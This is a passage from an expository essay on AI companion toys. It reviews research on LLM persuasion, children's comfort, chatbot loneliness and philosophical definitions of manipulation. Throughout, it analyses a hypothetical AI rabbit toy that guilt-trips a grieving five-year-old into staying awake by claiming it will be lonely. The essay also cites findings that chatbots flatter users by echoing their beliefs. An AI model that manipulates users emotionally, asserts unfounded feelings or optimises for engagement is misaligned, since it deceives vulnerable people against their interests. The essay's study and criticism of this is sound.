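The gap also depends on what users believe about the chatbot. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) simulated 23,400 conversations and found that about 34% of user messages treated the assistant as having a mind, for example by asking what it thought. When they instructed the assistant to be sycophantic, it presented itself as having a mind far more often, but the simulated users were no more likely to credit it with one. The results varied a lot with the model that played the user. For instance, making the user anxious about attachment raised the share of messages crediting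 the assistant with a mind by 2 to 24 percentage points. The study therefore can't show how a lonely five-year-old would react to a rabbit that claims to have feelings.

### Influence

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models can plan what others will believe. In a simulated building, the model had to move objects and send characters in and out of rooms until the characters held particular beliefs. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. All the models did better when the intended belief was true. People showed the same pattern, and it is harder to mislead someone when you have to control everything they see, so the models' better results with true beliefs needn't be a sign of honesty.

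Those characters were passive. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's April 2025 model o3 and human volunteers try to persuade a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader had to reveal some facts and hold back others, because a target who knew everything would choose a different proposal. In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, while in others it had to ask.

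In the first experiment, the target was a bot that responded only to relevant facts. In the second, people played a role with values the researchers gave them, and in the third, they acted on their own values.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 succeeded | People succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
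| Person playing a role | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |

o3 did no better than chance against the bot when it had to find out what the bot knew and wanted. But it persuaded people about as well as human persuaders did, while asking them very few questions. People volunteer information, and they also respond to a stream of plausible arguments that aren't tailored to them. The 94% comes from only 18 games, so it is unreliable as an exact figure. Persuasion did not always come at the target's expense. In the role-play experiment, people almost never ended up with a choice that was worse for them than the bot's would have been.

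This makes the girl's position look worse in one way. Current models are still patchy at understanding people deeply, but Moore and colleagues found that a model can be persuasive without that understanding, and is most persuasive when it is told the listener's state of mind. The girl tells the rabbit hers in her first sentence, when she says that she is sad and has to go to bed. A toy that keeps a record of earlier conversations would have much more to go on.

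### What face-value trust costs

How much the girl loses by believing what she hears depends on the speaker. Suppose that playing a little longer would be good for her on half of all evenings, and that a speaker says "playing longer is good for you" on all of those evenings and on 80% of the others.

Over 100 evenings she hears the sentence 50 times when it is true and 40 times when it is false. A listener who allows for the speaker's motive therefore puts the probability that it is true tonight at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.56. She started at 0.5, so she has learned almost nothing from the sentence. A listener who takes words at face value puts the probability at 1.

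Suppose instead that the speaker is a caregiver who says it on only 10% of the evenings when it is false, perhaps by mistake or because he is too tired to argue. The listener who allows for this ends at a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. The girl who takes him at his word still ends at 1, but that is now only slightly too high, and she believes something false on 5 evenings in 100 instead of 40.

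The difference matters when it changes what she does. If a late night does three times as much harm as a missed game, she should play on only when she is more than 75% sure. The careful listener would then play on when the caregiver urges her to stay, but go to bed when the biased speaker does. The trusting listener would play on both times, which is the wrong choice with the biased speaker.

It is reasonable for small children to believe the people who look after them, and a child who doubted everything would miss a lot of good advice. The trouble starts when she believes a speaker with other interests in the same way. Even a child who could discount what she hears would need some idea of how often that speaker says such a thing when it is false, and she cannot know that about a new toy.

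### Models of credulous listeners

In the illustration the speaker's habits are fixed, but a speaker who knows that listeners are credulous can exploit them. Such deception often works in real life, but standard game theory has trouble accounting for it. Crawford (2019) explains in *Deceived while Rational?* that if everyone is fully rational and the speaker's interests are opposed to the listener's, messages that are free to send carry no information and the listener ignores them. Economists have therefore built models in which some listeners are less sophisticated than others.

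In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) models lies about intentions when some players may not reason strategically. His motivating example is D-Day, when the Allies pretended to prepare a landing at Calais and then landed in Normandy. In some cases, rational players exploit the less rational ones without being fooled themselves. In others, rational players behave unpredictably in a way that protects everyone from exploitation. The presence of sophisticated people may therefore protect the credulous, but this isn't guaranteed.

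Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, work out how far a speaker will exaggerate to an audience in which some people believe every word. In their simplest example, the truth is a number *x* and the speaker wants the audience's average response to be higher by *b*. A share *α* of listeners is credulous. The others know how the speaker behaves and can work out the truth from the message. The speaker then announces

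*x* + *b*/*α*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 more minutes of play would be best for children tonight, and a company wants them to play for 30 on average, so *b* is 10. If all the children are credulous, the company recommends 30 minutes. If half are, it recommends 40. The credulous children play for 40 minutes, the others see through the message and play for 20, and the average is 30. If only a fifth are credulous, it recommends 70. In each case the average is the 30 minutes the company wanted.

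In this model, credulous listeners do worst when they are rare, because the speaker exaggerates more to offset everyone else's scepticism. A small child might therefore be worse off with a product made mainly for sceptical adults than with one made for children her own age. The result assumes that everyone hears the same message, as with an advertisement, and that the speaker can exaggerate without limit. But a chatbot composes each reply separately, and exaggeration has limits, since few people would believe a recommendation to play for nine hours.

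Kartik and colleagues also argue that when all listeners are rational, a biased financial firm gains by separating its research from its investment business, because people will then believe its reports. When some listeners are credulous, the firm profits from deceiving them and may not separate the two voluntarily. They conclude that requiring the separation protects credulous listeners without harming sophisticated ones.

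Competition between speakers is another possible remedy, which *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines for information that the listener can verify. A sophisticated, well-informed listener may not need competing speakers. Competition is generally not enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed listener, but it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the listener is trying to promote the speakers' welfare.

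Two toys from rival companies would therefore do little to help the girl, because both companies want her to keep playing. Her father wants her to sleep, so he can better counter what a toy tells her, at least about things she can check, which do not include the rabbit's feelings.

### Parents have the same advantage

Talking to someone who can't read your motives is not wrong in itself. An infant has almost no idea of its mother's motives, while she can often tell from its cry whether it is hungry or tired. This gap is wider than the one between the girl and the rabbit. The mother uses it all day to change how the infant feels and what it does, and nobody thinks she should be less perceptive.

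The special authority of parents doesn't explain this, since people feel the same about a nurse who sees that a child is frightened of a needle and knows how to distract her. But they would object strongly to an uncle who used the same skill to make her keep a secret from her parents. Likewise, the formula *b*/*α* gives no exaggeration if *b* is zero, however many listeners are credulous. So a large gap does not seem bad in itself, but it removes one of the listener's protections, which makes the speaker's aims and honest mistakes matter much more.

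Parents and companies differ most obviously in their interests. A father's interests aren't identical to his daughter's, and most parents have at some point falsely told a child that the playground was closed. But *b* is usually small for him, because if he keeps her up late, he has to get her out of bed in the morning. For a company, *b* depends on the business model. A company that sells a toy once for a fixed price gains little from a fifth song, while one that sells subscriptions may gain a good deal, unless tired parents cancel.

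Accountability can make up for some of this. A father may have to explain himself to the girl's mother, her teacher and eventually the girl herself. Courts, regulators and angry customers can hold a company to account, but only if somebody finds out what the toy told her. In the same mathematical setting, if all listeners are credulous and the speaker's penalty is *k* times the square of the exaggeration, the speaker's best exaggeration is *b*/(1 + *k*). When *k* is 4, the extra ten minutes shrink to two. If hardly any speakers expect to be penalized, *k* is close to zero. Toys have one advantage over unaudited bedtime talks with parents, because a company can keep records for an auditor to check.

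The number of children matters too. A father's bad habit affects his own family, but a manufacturer can change how all its toys talk by changing one instruction. If each toy said something harmful on one night in a thousand, a single family might never notice, but with 100,000 toys in use it would happen to about a hundred children every night. The manufacturer can also do something no parent could, which is to compare replies across all those children and learn which replies keep them talking. But the same data can reveal a problem that no family would spot, and one update can fix it in every toy.

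Optimisation for engagement seems the most worrying difference. Parents also learn from what works. If a biscuit stops his daughter's crying, a father may offer one again, but he also notices whether she eats her dinner and sleeps well. Training that rewards a chatbot mainly for keeping users talking has no such check, and the chatbot's pleas to stay would probably become more effective as it got better at reading the child.

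A talking toy doesn't have to work this way. A company could sell one for a fixed price, train it to end conversations at bedtime and let outsiders check the company's records. It would then have little to gain from keeping the girl awake, even if its model could read her as well as the rabbit's does.

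## What comforting is and when it helps

Even a company with nothing to gain from keeping the girl awake would have to decide what its toy should say to a sad child. Good intentions aren't enough to decide this, since people who say "it was only a hamster" usually mean well.

### Aim, means and results

Researchers mostly define comforting by its aim of relieving distress, as Zdybel (2015) does in *Emotional Support*, following the communication researcher Brant Burleson. By this definition, a clumsy remark can be a failed attempt at comfort, while a television programme that happens to cheer someone up isn't comforting them.

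According to *The use of supportive communication when responding to older people's emotional distress*, Burleson also thought comforting should make people feel better now and leave them better able to cope with later upsets. These goals can conflict. If the girl's father let her watch cartoons until midnight, she would probably feel better tonight, but she would learn little about how to bear a loss.

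How best to comfort a child depends on what the child can understand. A hug or a low, slow voice works on a baby who knows no words. Distraction only requires the child to attend to something else, such as a toy's sheep song. Naming the feeling requires the child to know some words, and it can help her see that her sadness has a cause and that somebody has noticed it.

Reappraisal, which means coming to see an event differently, is harder for the girl. If she thinks the hamster died because she forgot to say goodnight, her father can explain that the hamster was old and ill. When a problem can be solved, as with a lost shoe, solving it is often best. Nobody can bring the hamster back, but she and her father can plan where to bury him.

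A baby can do little about its own distress, so a caregiver does most of the soothing, by rocking, feeding and talking to it. Psychologists call this *co-regulation*, because the adult and child manage the child's emotion together. Toddlers do more themselves, such as fetching a blanket or a parent. A five-year-old can sometimes sing herself the song her father usually sings, and a few years later she may be able to tell herself that the sadness will pass. The change is gradual and never complete, since adults also ring a friend after a bad day.

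Good comfort therefore often gives a young child something she can later do alone. The sheep song might do this if she learns it, but the plea does not.

Whether a child stops crying is only a rough guide to whether comforting has worked. Aaron, Conran and Kiel (2026) point out in *Family Accommodation and Preschool Dysregulated Fear Interact to Predict Child Anxiety* that children past toddlerhood learn to show less emotion in their faces and voices, particularly with unfamiliar people.

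### Burleson's scale

Burleson developed the best-known way to rate comforting messages, building on work by James Applegate. It measures *person-centredness*, or how far a message acknowledges the distressed person's feelings, treats them as legitimate and helps the person make sense of them. In one of Burleson's tasks, which Zdybel reprints, the participant imagines that a best friend is the only one in the class not invited to a birthday party, and says what would make the friend feel better.

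The scale has nine levels. Messages at levels 1 to 3 deny the other person's feelings, those at levels 4 to 6 recognise them implicitly, and those at levels 7 to 9 recognise them explicitly. The examples here are invented to fit the girl.

| Level | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Condemns the feeling | "Big girls don't cry about hamsters. Stop it." |
| 2 | Disputes that there is a reason for it | "There's nothing to be sad about. It was only a hamster." |
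| 3 | Ignores it | "You've still got the goldfish, so be happy about that." |
| 4 | Diverts attention | "Let's sing the sheep song!" |
| 5 | Acknowledges it without helping her understand it or cope | "I'm sorry your hamster died. I'm sorry you're sad." |
| 6 | Explains the event but not the feeling | "Hamsters only live for about two years, and he was very old." |
| 7 | Names the feeling without discussing its source | "I know you feel sad, but lots of people love you." |
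| 8 | Names the feeling and explains it | "You're sad because he died. You looked after him every day, so of course you miss him." |
| 9 | Helps her see the feeling in a wider context | "I felt like that when my dog died. It hurt a lot, and later I liked remembering him." |

The toy's first reply is at level 8 and the song at level 4. The story about sleep is harder to place because "Don't be sad" tells the girl how to feel, which belongs near the bottom, but the rest is an explanation meant to reduce her distress, as at level 6. The scale doesn't measure honesty. Burleson's example for level 6 is saying that an invitation may have got lost in the mail, which the speaker may have no reason to believe.

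It also doesn't measure motive. The plea would score badly because it is about the rabbit's sadness instead of the girl's. But a company could easily write a plea that scores well: "You miss him because you loved him so much. I understand that better than anyone, so stay and tell me more."

The scale predicts fairly well what people find helpful. In *The Impact of Emotional Distress on the Perceived Effectiveness* (Janson, 2012), participants rated messages for imagined upsets. Highly person-centred messages improved feelings most, followed by moderate and then low ones, however upsetting the situation was. *Consoling the Bereaved* describes a study in which 105 bereaved young adults ranked advice and attempts to minimise their feelings as generally unhelpful. They valued having someone present, willing to listen and expressing care.

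*Mapping the terrain of person-centered supportive conversations* analysed 223 conversations with listeners whom the researchers had trained to be good, middling or bad at this kind of comfort. Even in the highly person-centred conversations, only 24% of the turns reached the top levels in the table. As *Say you'll be there* notes, much of the research uses such trained listeners, so we can learn less from it about what friends do for each other, and less still about five-year-olds, for whom a level 9 message may be too long.

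### Comfort that gives no reasons

Janson explains that Burleson and Daena Goldsmith proposed in 1998 that lasting relief comes from reappraisal, and that a good comforter helps the distressed person reach a new view of what happened by talking about it. On this theory, comforting talk would be close to rational persuasion.

*How does the comforting process work?* tested this with 258 people, each of whom described an upsetting event to a trained listener. The listeners varied in how person-centred and how warm in manner they were. Person-centred comfort encouraged people to put their thoughts into words, as the theory predicts. Person-centredness and warmth also improved people's feelings directly, and not only by this route. A direct effect in a statistical model is whatever the measured steps don't explain, so some of it may come from reasoning that the researchers didn't measure. Such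 reasoning can hardly explain why a baby calms down when someone rocks it.

Comfort may work better if the recipient doesn't notice it. Janson describes a diary study by Niall Bolger and colleagues (2000) of couples in which one partner was preparing for the New York bar exam. The examinees coped better when their partners reported giving support that the examinees had not recorded. A later experiment by Bolger and David Amarel (2007) makes it less likely that this is only because people who notice a lot of support are having a worse week.

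Participants in one experiment had to give a speech, and a stooge helped them prepare. The stooge either told the participant that she looked as if she could use some help and gave her advice, or asked the experimenter for the same advice, as if for herself, while the participant listened. Those who overheard the advice were less distressed. The open offer of help did no good or made things worse, probably in part because it implied that the participant couldn't cope. The more comforting method was therefore hidden and slightly dishonest, since the stooge only pretended to need advice.

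A father who hums while he tucks his daughter in comforts her without giving her a reason to feel better, and he may prefer that she doesn't notice what he is doing. If influence were manipulative whenever it bypassed reasoning, most good care of small children would be manipulation. An objection to the plea therefore has to rest on something else, such as whose interests it serves. Hiding the influence doesn't seem to be enough to make it manipulative either, at least when the person would be grateful to find out.

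### Comfort that keeps a problem going

Some responses feel like comfort to both people and still do harm over time, although neither is manipulating the other. Suppose the girl starts asking at bedtime whether she will die in her sleep too, and her father says no and stays until she falls asleep. Doing this once is ordinary kindness, but she may ask again the next night, and three times the night after.

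Psychologists use the term *family accommodation* for relatives repeatedly changing what they do to spare a child anxiety. Common forms include reassuring the child, speaking for her, and helping her avoid what she fears. Accommodation persists because it lowers her fear in the short run, which encourages her to ask for reassurance again and her relatives to give it. She never finds out that she could have managed the fear herself.

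Aaron and colleagues followed 138 children and their mothers. Children who received more accommodation at age four tended to be more anxious at five, even after adjusting for their anxiety at four. The link was strongest in children who were very shy in situations with little to fear. However, the mothers reported both the accommodation and the anxiety, so a worried mother might have rated both highly.

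A trial of a treatment called SPACE (Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions) provides better evidence that parents' responses matter. Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020), in *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders either to cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the standard talking treatment, or to SPACE, in which the therapist saw only the parents. Both programmes ran for 12 weekly hour-long sessions, and SPACE taught parents to identify accommodations, plan how to reduce them and cope with the child's reaction (NIH, *Supportive parenting can reduce child's anxiety*, 2019).

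SPACE did no worse than CBT on ratings by parents, children and independent evaluators. Accommodation fell in both groups, but more under SPACE. The trial had no untreated group and can't prove that the drop in accommodation helped the children. But it suggests that changing what parents say and do can help an anxious child about as much as treating the child directly.

Parents in SPACE learn a supportive response that combines acceptance of the child's distress with confidence that she can tolerate it, as described in a follow-up analysis, Lebowitz, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues' *Moderators of response to child-based and parent-based child anxiety treatment* (2021). The girl's father might say, "I know you're frightened, and I know you can get through it." He would still be comforting her, without answering for the fourth time her question about dying.

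A chatbot could easily do worse than a tired father here, because it can keep answering the same question all night. *Reassurance Robots* (2026), an analysis of 100 Reddit posts about AI and obsessive-compulsive disorder, suggests that some people already use chatbots for repeated reassurance, though the posts can't show how common this is.

Friends can get into a similar loop. Rose (2002), in *Co-Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys*, introduced the term *co-rumination* for repeatedly discussing problems together, speculating about them and dwelling on the bad feelings. She surveyed 608 pupils in grades three to nine, roughly ages 8 to 15, to test whether this habit could be good for a friendship but bad for the friends' moods. Later research broadly agrees. *Problem Talk in Adolescence* reports that co-rumination goes with closer friendships but also predicts more symptoms of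 anxiety and depression.

Co-rumination seems to do harm when the friends never move on. *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination* explains that it worsens mood particularly when neither friend tries distraction or problem solving. This usefully corrects Burleson's scale, which puts distraction at level 4. After half an hour of level 8 messages about the hamster, switching to the sheep song may be kinder.

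Co-rumination isn't bad for everyone, though. Van Zalk and Tillfors (2017), in *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, followed 526 adolescents, aged 14 on average. Among the more socially anxious, co-rumination with online friends weakened the link between social anxiety and later depressive symptoms. For a teenager who finds it hard to talk to anyone, going over problems with a friend may be better than keeping them to herself.

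Agreement that only pleases can also be mistaken for comfort. If the girl says her father doesn't care about the hamster because he went back to work after lunch, a friend could say, "That must have hurt," or "You're right, he doesn't care." She might like the second answer more, but it supports a belief that is probably false and might keep her from going to him for a hug. Zdybel makes a related argument that a feeling is real even if the thinking behind it is mistaken.

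*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that chatbots tend to echo users' beliefs at the expense of the truth. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* adds that their agreeable manner removes some of the vulnerability and risk of talking to a person. That may be a relief to a child on a bad evening, but she also needs some practice with friends who disagree with her.

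### The kind untruth

Telling a child "Your hamster is only sleeping" is an example of what psychologists call *parenting by lying*, in which parents lie to their children to influence how they feel or behave. *Parenting by Lying* (Setoh, Low and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research and gives a similar example, the dead pet that "went to live on a farm". The term also covers false threats, such as warning that the police will come, and false praise for bad piano playing.

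The first published study of parenting by lying, according to *Exposure to Parenting by Lying in Childhood*, was an anthropologist's account of Mayan farmers in southern Mexico, who told their children about rabid animals to stop them from wandering off. Gail Heyman and colleagues later asked parents in the United States and China about lying to their children. Setoh and colleagues' review reports that about 78% of American and 98% of Chinese parents admitted to it, while *Exposure to Parenting by Lying in Childhood* puts the American figure at 84%. Parents who felt strongly about teaching their children not to lie were just as likely to lie to them. In another study, 90% of young American adults said their parents had lied to them, but only 5% said their parents had lied often.

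Several studies link such lies to later problems. *Dataset on childhood exposure to parenting by lying* (Setoh, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes an online survey of 377 young adults in Singapore. Those who remembered their parents lying to them more often in childhood tended to report lying more to their parents now and having more problems such as aggression and anxiety.

Reliance on memory weakens this evidence, because someone who gets on badly with his parents may remember more of their lies. Studies of children partly avoid this problem. In a study of 11- and 12-year-olds in Singapore, described in Setoh and colleagues' review, the children's reports largely matched their parents'. Children who reported more lies from their parents also lied more to them and were less well adjusted. In a Canadian study of 6- to 12-year-olds, children whose parents lied to them more were more likely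 to lie in the laboratory.

All these studies are correlational. A difficult child may provoke more lies, or parents with poor self-control may both lie more and handle other things badly. Experiments come closer to showing cause, and in some of them young children trusted an adult less after the adult lied to them, and lied more in return. But the adult was a stranger, and the researchers measured only the immediate reaction. A secure attachment to the parents seems to weaken the link between lies and later problems, but only one study has tested this.

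The biggest limitation in the girl's case is that the usual measures don't separate lies that spare a child's feelings from lies that frighten her into obeying, so "Your hamster is sleeping" and "the police will put you in jail" can count towards the same score. Setoh and colleagues suggest that benevolent lies might have good effects, but nobody has properly tested this. The research gives no good reason to think that one gentle lie about a hamster does lasting damage, but it doesn't show that such lies are harmless.

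The stronger objection to this lie is what it would lead her to expect. She may become afraid of sleep, wait for the hamster to wake up, or be upset if her father starts digging a grave. A true statement, such as "He isn't cold and nothing hurts him any more," could give her much of the same comfort. So the story probably makes the evening quieter but a later conversation harder.

But not every false sentence is a lie. If the girl knows the hamster is dead and asks her father to pretend the hamster is dreaming about her, they are playing a game. A grandmother who says the hamster is in heaven may believe it. *Consoling the Bereaved* notes that sympathy cards often contain such thoughts, and that suggestions of a reunion with the dead count as moderately person-centred.

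If a widow with dementia keeps asking for her husband and can't remember the answer, the truth may give her the same shock each time she hears it. She may also never discover a kind lie, whereas the girl will discover one, probably within days.

### What chatbots do for loneliness and distress

People often feel better just after talking to a companion chatbot. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) tracked daily chats for a week and found that people were less lonely after chatting than before. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in the control group, perhaps because the researchers' daily check-ins felt caring. If so, part of the relief may come simply from having someone check in.

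Longer controlled studies have mostly found little lasting benefit from chatbot companionship. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in a broader measure of social health. The chatbot group wanted company and support more after one and two weeks, but not at the end.

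People who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships with family and friends more, usually for the better, but their social health scores did not support this. Replika was less habit-forming than the games. In a survey four weeks after the study, 22% of respondents had kept using the chatbot for at least a few days, compared with 62% for the games. This is reassuring about adults paid to try it, but people who seek out a companion may be more likely to keep using it.

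UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a randomised study in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting another new student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot eased loneliness no more than the journal did. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

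Making the chatbot friendlier may not change this. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment in which researchers adjusted models to seek a relationship with the user to different degrees. Relationship-seeking models lifted people's mood at first, but the effect faded with repeated use. Over the month, relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04).

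Heavy use may be a problem. Fang and colleagues had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it ended up slightly lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person started on these measures. But participants chose how long to talk, so unhappiness may have led to heavier use, and the study had no group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues also cite research on Replika in which emotionally dependent users often felt that the chatbot had needs they must attend to, and the toy's plea could encourage the same feeling.

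Longer observational studies suggest the same. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users spent less time with people. Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults four times in a year and linked even small increases in chatbot use to greater loneliness, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Both studies can suggest a cause but not establish one.

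Chatbots that deliver a structured treatment have a better record. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviewed 14 studies and found consistent short-term reductions in depressive symptoms, with mixed results for anxiety. In one trial, students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks improved more than students who received only information, by a moderate 0.44 standard deviations. These programs teach exercises that people can keep using on their own, which resembles a parent's co-regulation more than companionship does.

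There is much less evidence on minors. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis covering adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots helped overall. Those that choose from prepared replies helped most reliably, while results varied for generative ones, the kind inside the rabbit. *I am here for you* (2025) found that chatbots with a relational style appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents, but a chatbot can appeal to a lonely teenager without helping. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time, found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

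No trial seems to have tested whether a chatbot can comfort a five-year-old. Such a trial would need to compare the toy with something parents already use, such as a familiar song or ten minutes with her father. Besides recording when she stopped crying, it would need to measure outcomes such as how long she took to fall asleep and whether she talked to anyone about the hamster the next day.

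## What manipulation is, and whether soothing a child counts

A trial could show whether a toy's replies help a grieving child sleep, but not whether they manipulate her, because that depends on how manipulation is defined. Philosophers mostly test their definitions on examples about adults, such as a voter, a patient or Shakespeare's Othello. Applied to small children, some definitions count nearly all soothing as manipulation, while others imply that nobody can manipulate a baby.

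Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026) starts from tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative, such as nagging, peer pressure, guilt trips and gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on yours). A good definition of manipulation should cover these tactics but not harmless ones, like dressing up for a job interview. Noggle is not neutral, since two of the leading definitions are his own.

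### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence. According to Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021), they mean influence that people aren't conscious of and "couldn't easily become aware of", even if they tried to work out what was affecting their decision.

Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who cites the survival rate for that reason fits the definition, because patients don't notice the influence. The definition also separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both work in the open.

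The usual objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden is that a lot of it is obvious. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the victim of a guilt trip often knows what the other person wants. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's real intention has to be hidden, or at least deniable, but the teenager's intention is plain too.

The problem is worse with a young listener, because a toddler can't easily become aware of most of what adults do to influence him. Nearly all care of a toddler would then count as manipulation. So would all four of the toy's replies, since even the one that names the girl's feeling works partly through its tone.

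Asking what an adult would notice instead doesn't help, because any adult would recognise "Don't go, I'll be lonely without you" as a guilt trip. By that standard, the plea would be the reply least likely to count as manipulation.

Defenders can answer that hiddenness is only one of several requirements for manipulation. Klenk points out that a nurse who assists in your operation affects you without your noticing, and nobody would call that manipulation. This answer means that ordinary care doesn't have to count as manipulation, but the difference between them then depends on the other requirements.

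### Trickery

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone adjusting three levers in another person's mind: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to their situation. Desires should follow what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. To manipulate someone is to try to move one of these levers away from what the manipulator takes to be its ideal setting.

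One of Noggle's examples resembles the plea. Hansel wants Chinese food and Gretel wants Lebanese. They have agreed to take turns and it is her turn to choose, so Hansel sulks. Gretel already knows what he would like, so she learns nothing new from the sulking. He is trying to make his wishes weigh more with her than they should. In the same way, the girl knows it is bedtime, and the plea makes the rabbit's supposed wishes weigh more than her need for sleep.

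By this definition, the method of influence doesn't by itself determine whether someone is manipulating. Someone who describes a famine vividly so that a listener feels as sad as the famine warrants is appealing to emotion without manipulating. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling". A father who sings to his daughter because he thinks she has dwelt on the hamster long enough for one evening would be doing something similar.

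Telling the girl that the hamster is sleeping does count as manipulation, however kindly meant, because it is an attempt to make her believe something false. Anne Barnhill's 2014 version of the definition is more lenient. It adds that the person must fall short of the ideal in a way that typically isn't, or is unlikely to be, in that person's own interest. A grandparent could then argue that the untruth was good for the girl, but it would actually have to be good for her.

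Critics object that some manipulation involves no trick. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a terrible cook who tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats what he has made. She may have an accurate view of both him and the situation. Klenk also describes a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. Klenk considers this manipulative, even though the manager wants the pupils to eat salad and has no wish to give them faulty beliefs or feelings.

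### Whether the feeling fits the facts

Noggle's treatment of emotions is the most promising part of his account, because whether a feeling suits the facts doesn't depend on how much the listener can notice or work out. His general rule is that a negative emotion is appropriate when someone wants something to be so and correctly believes that it isn't. Each emotion also has its own conditions. In one of his examples, Peter, Paul and Mary plan a picnic and Mary has to cancel. Peter has reason to be a little sad. Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make Peter angry with her, which is manipulative because she has done nothing to deserve anger.

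The girl's sadness fits her situation, because she loved her hamster and he is dead. The reply that names her feeling leaves the sadness as it is and truthfully explains where it comes from. If she calms down because she thinks he is asleep, her relief rests on a false belief, so it doesn't fit.

The plea could make the child feel pity or guilt. Pity fits only if the rabbit will be lonely. Guilt fits only if leaving is also wrong, and a five-year-old does nothing wrong by going to bed at bedtime. When a lonely grandmother says the same words, the child's sadness at parting fits. But if the grandmother kept on until the child felt guilty about going home, she would be asking for a feeling that didn't fit, even though everything she said was true.

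Even if nobody can be sure whether a language model feels anything, and so whether pity is appropriate, the plea is still unacceptable. Noggle counts it as direct deception to assert something you don't believe in order to make someone else believe it. A person who thinks it barely possible that the rabbit gets lonely doesn't believe that it will be lonely tonight, so couldn't honestly tell the girl that it will.

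The strength of the feeling matters too. A small chance that the toy is lonely might warrant some curiosity or mild concern, but not what a child feels when she thinks she is abandoning a friend. If the chance were large enough to worry about, the company would be responsible and could redesign the toy, which would be a better remedy than keeping a child up late.

If some machines did have feelings, a girl who had learned to laugh at all such pleas might make the opposite mistake and ignore real distress. An honest toy can avoid both mistakes at bedtime by saying good night without mentioning any feelings of its own.

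Noggle himself raises a problem with fit, which is whose standards decide what is appropriate. He considers objective standards, the target's standards and the influencer's standards, and chooses the influencer's. This makes manipulation parallel to lying, which depends on what the liar believes, and it means that people can tell whether they are manipulating someone. He accepts the awkward result that a sincere racist who stirs up fear of other races isn't manipulating anyone, though the racist's behaviour may be worse than manipulation.

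Judging manipulation by the influencer's standards gives the girl little protection. A designer who sincerely thought that the toy got lonely would not count as manipulating her, and a language model may have no view at all. Judging by her own standards is no better, since Kim and colleagues found that children her age tend to believe that a chatbot has feelings. She may well think that guilt is the right response.

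Objective standards therefore seem best when the listener is a small child. Noggle doubts that anyone can state them, because reasonable people disagree about whether an insult calls for anger or only annoyance. But we can still judge the easier cases, since few reasonable people would deny that a pet's death is something to be sad about, or think that a child should feel guilty for going to sleep.

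A second problem is that comfort often reduces a feeling that fits. If the girl ought to be sad, the sheep song might seem to move her away from the ideal. But nobody has to feel every appropriate emotion all the time, and at bedtime she can do nothing more for the hamster. If her father spent the next week starting a song whenever she mentioned the hamster, though, he would be keeping her from a feeling she has good reason to have.

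Judging by fit alone also misses some cases. A toy could keep her awake until ten with true and tender remarks about the hamster. Her sadness would fit each time, but she would still lose two hours' sleep because a company benefits from long conversations. To object to that, we need to consider why the speaker is talking as well as what the child feels.

### Pressure and mistakes

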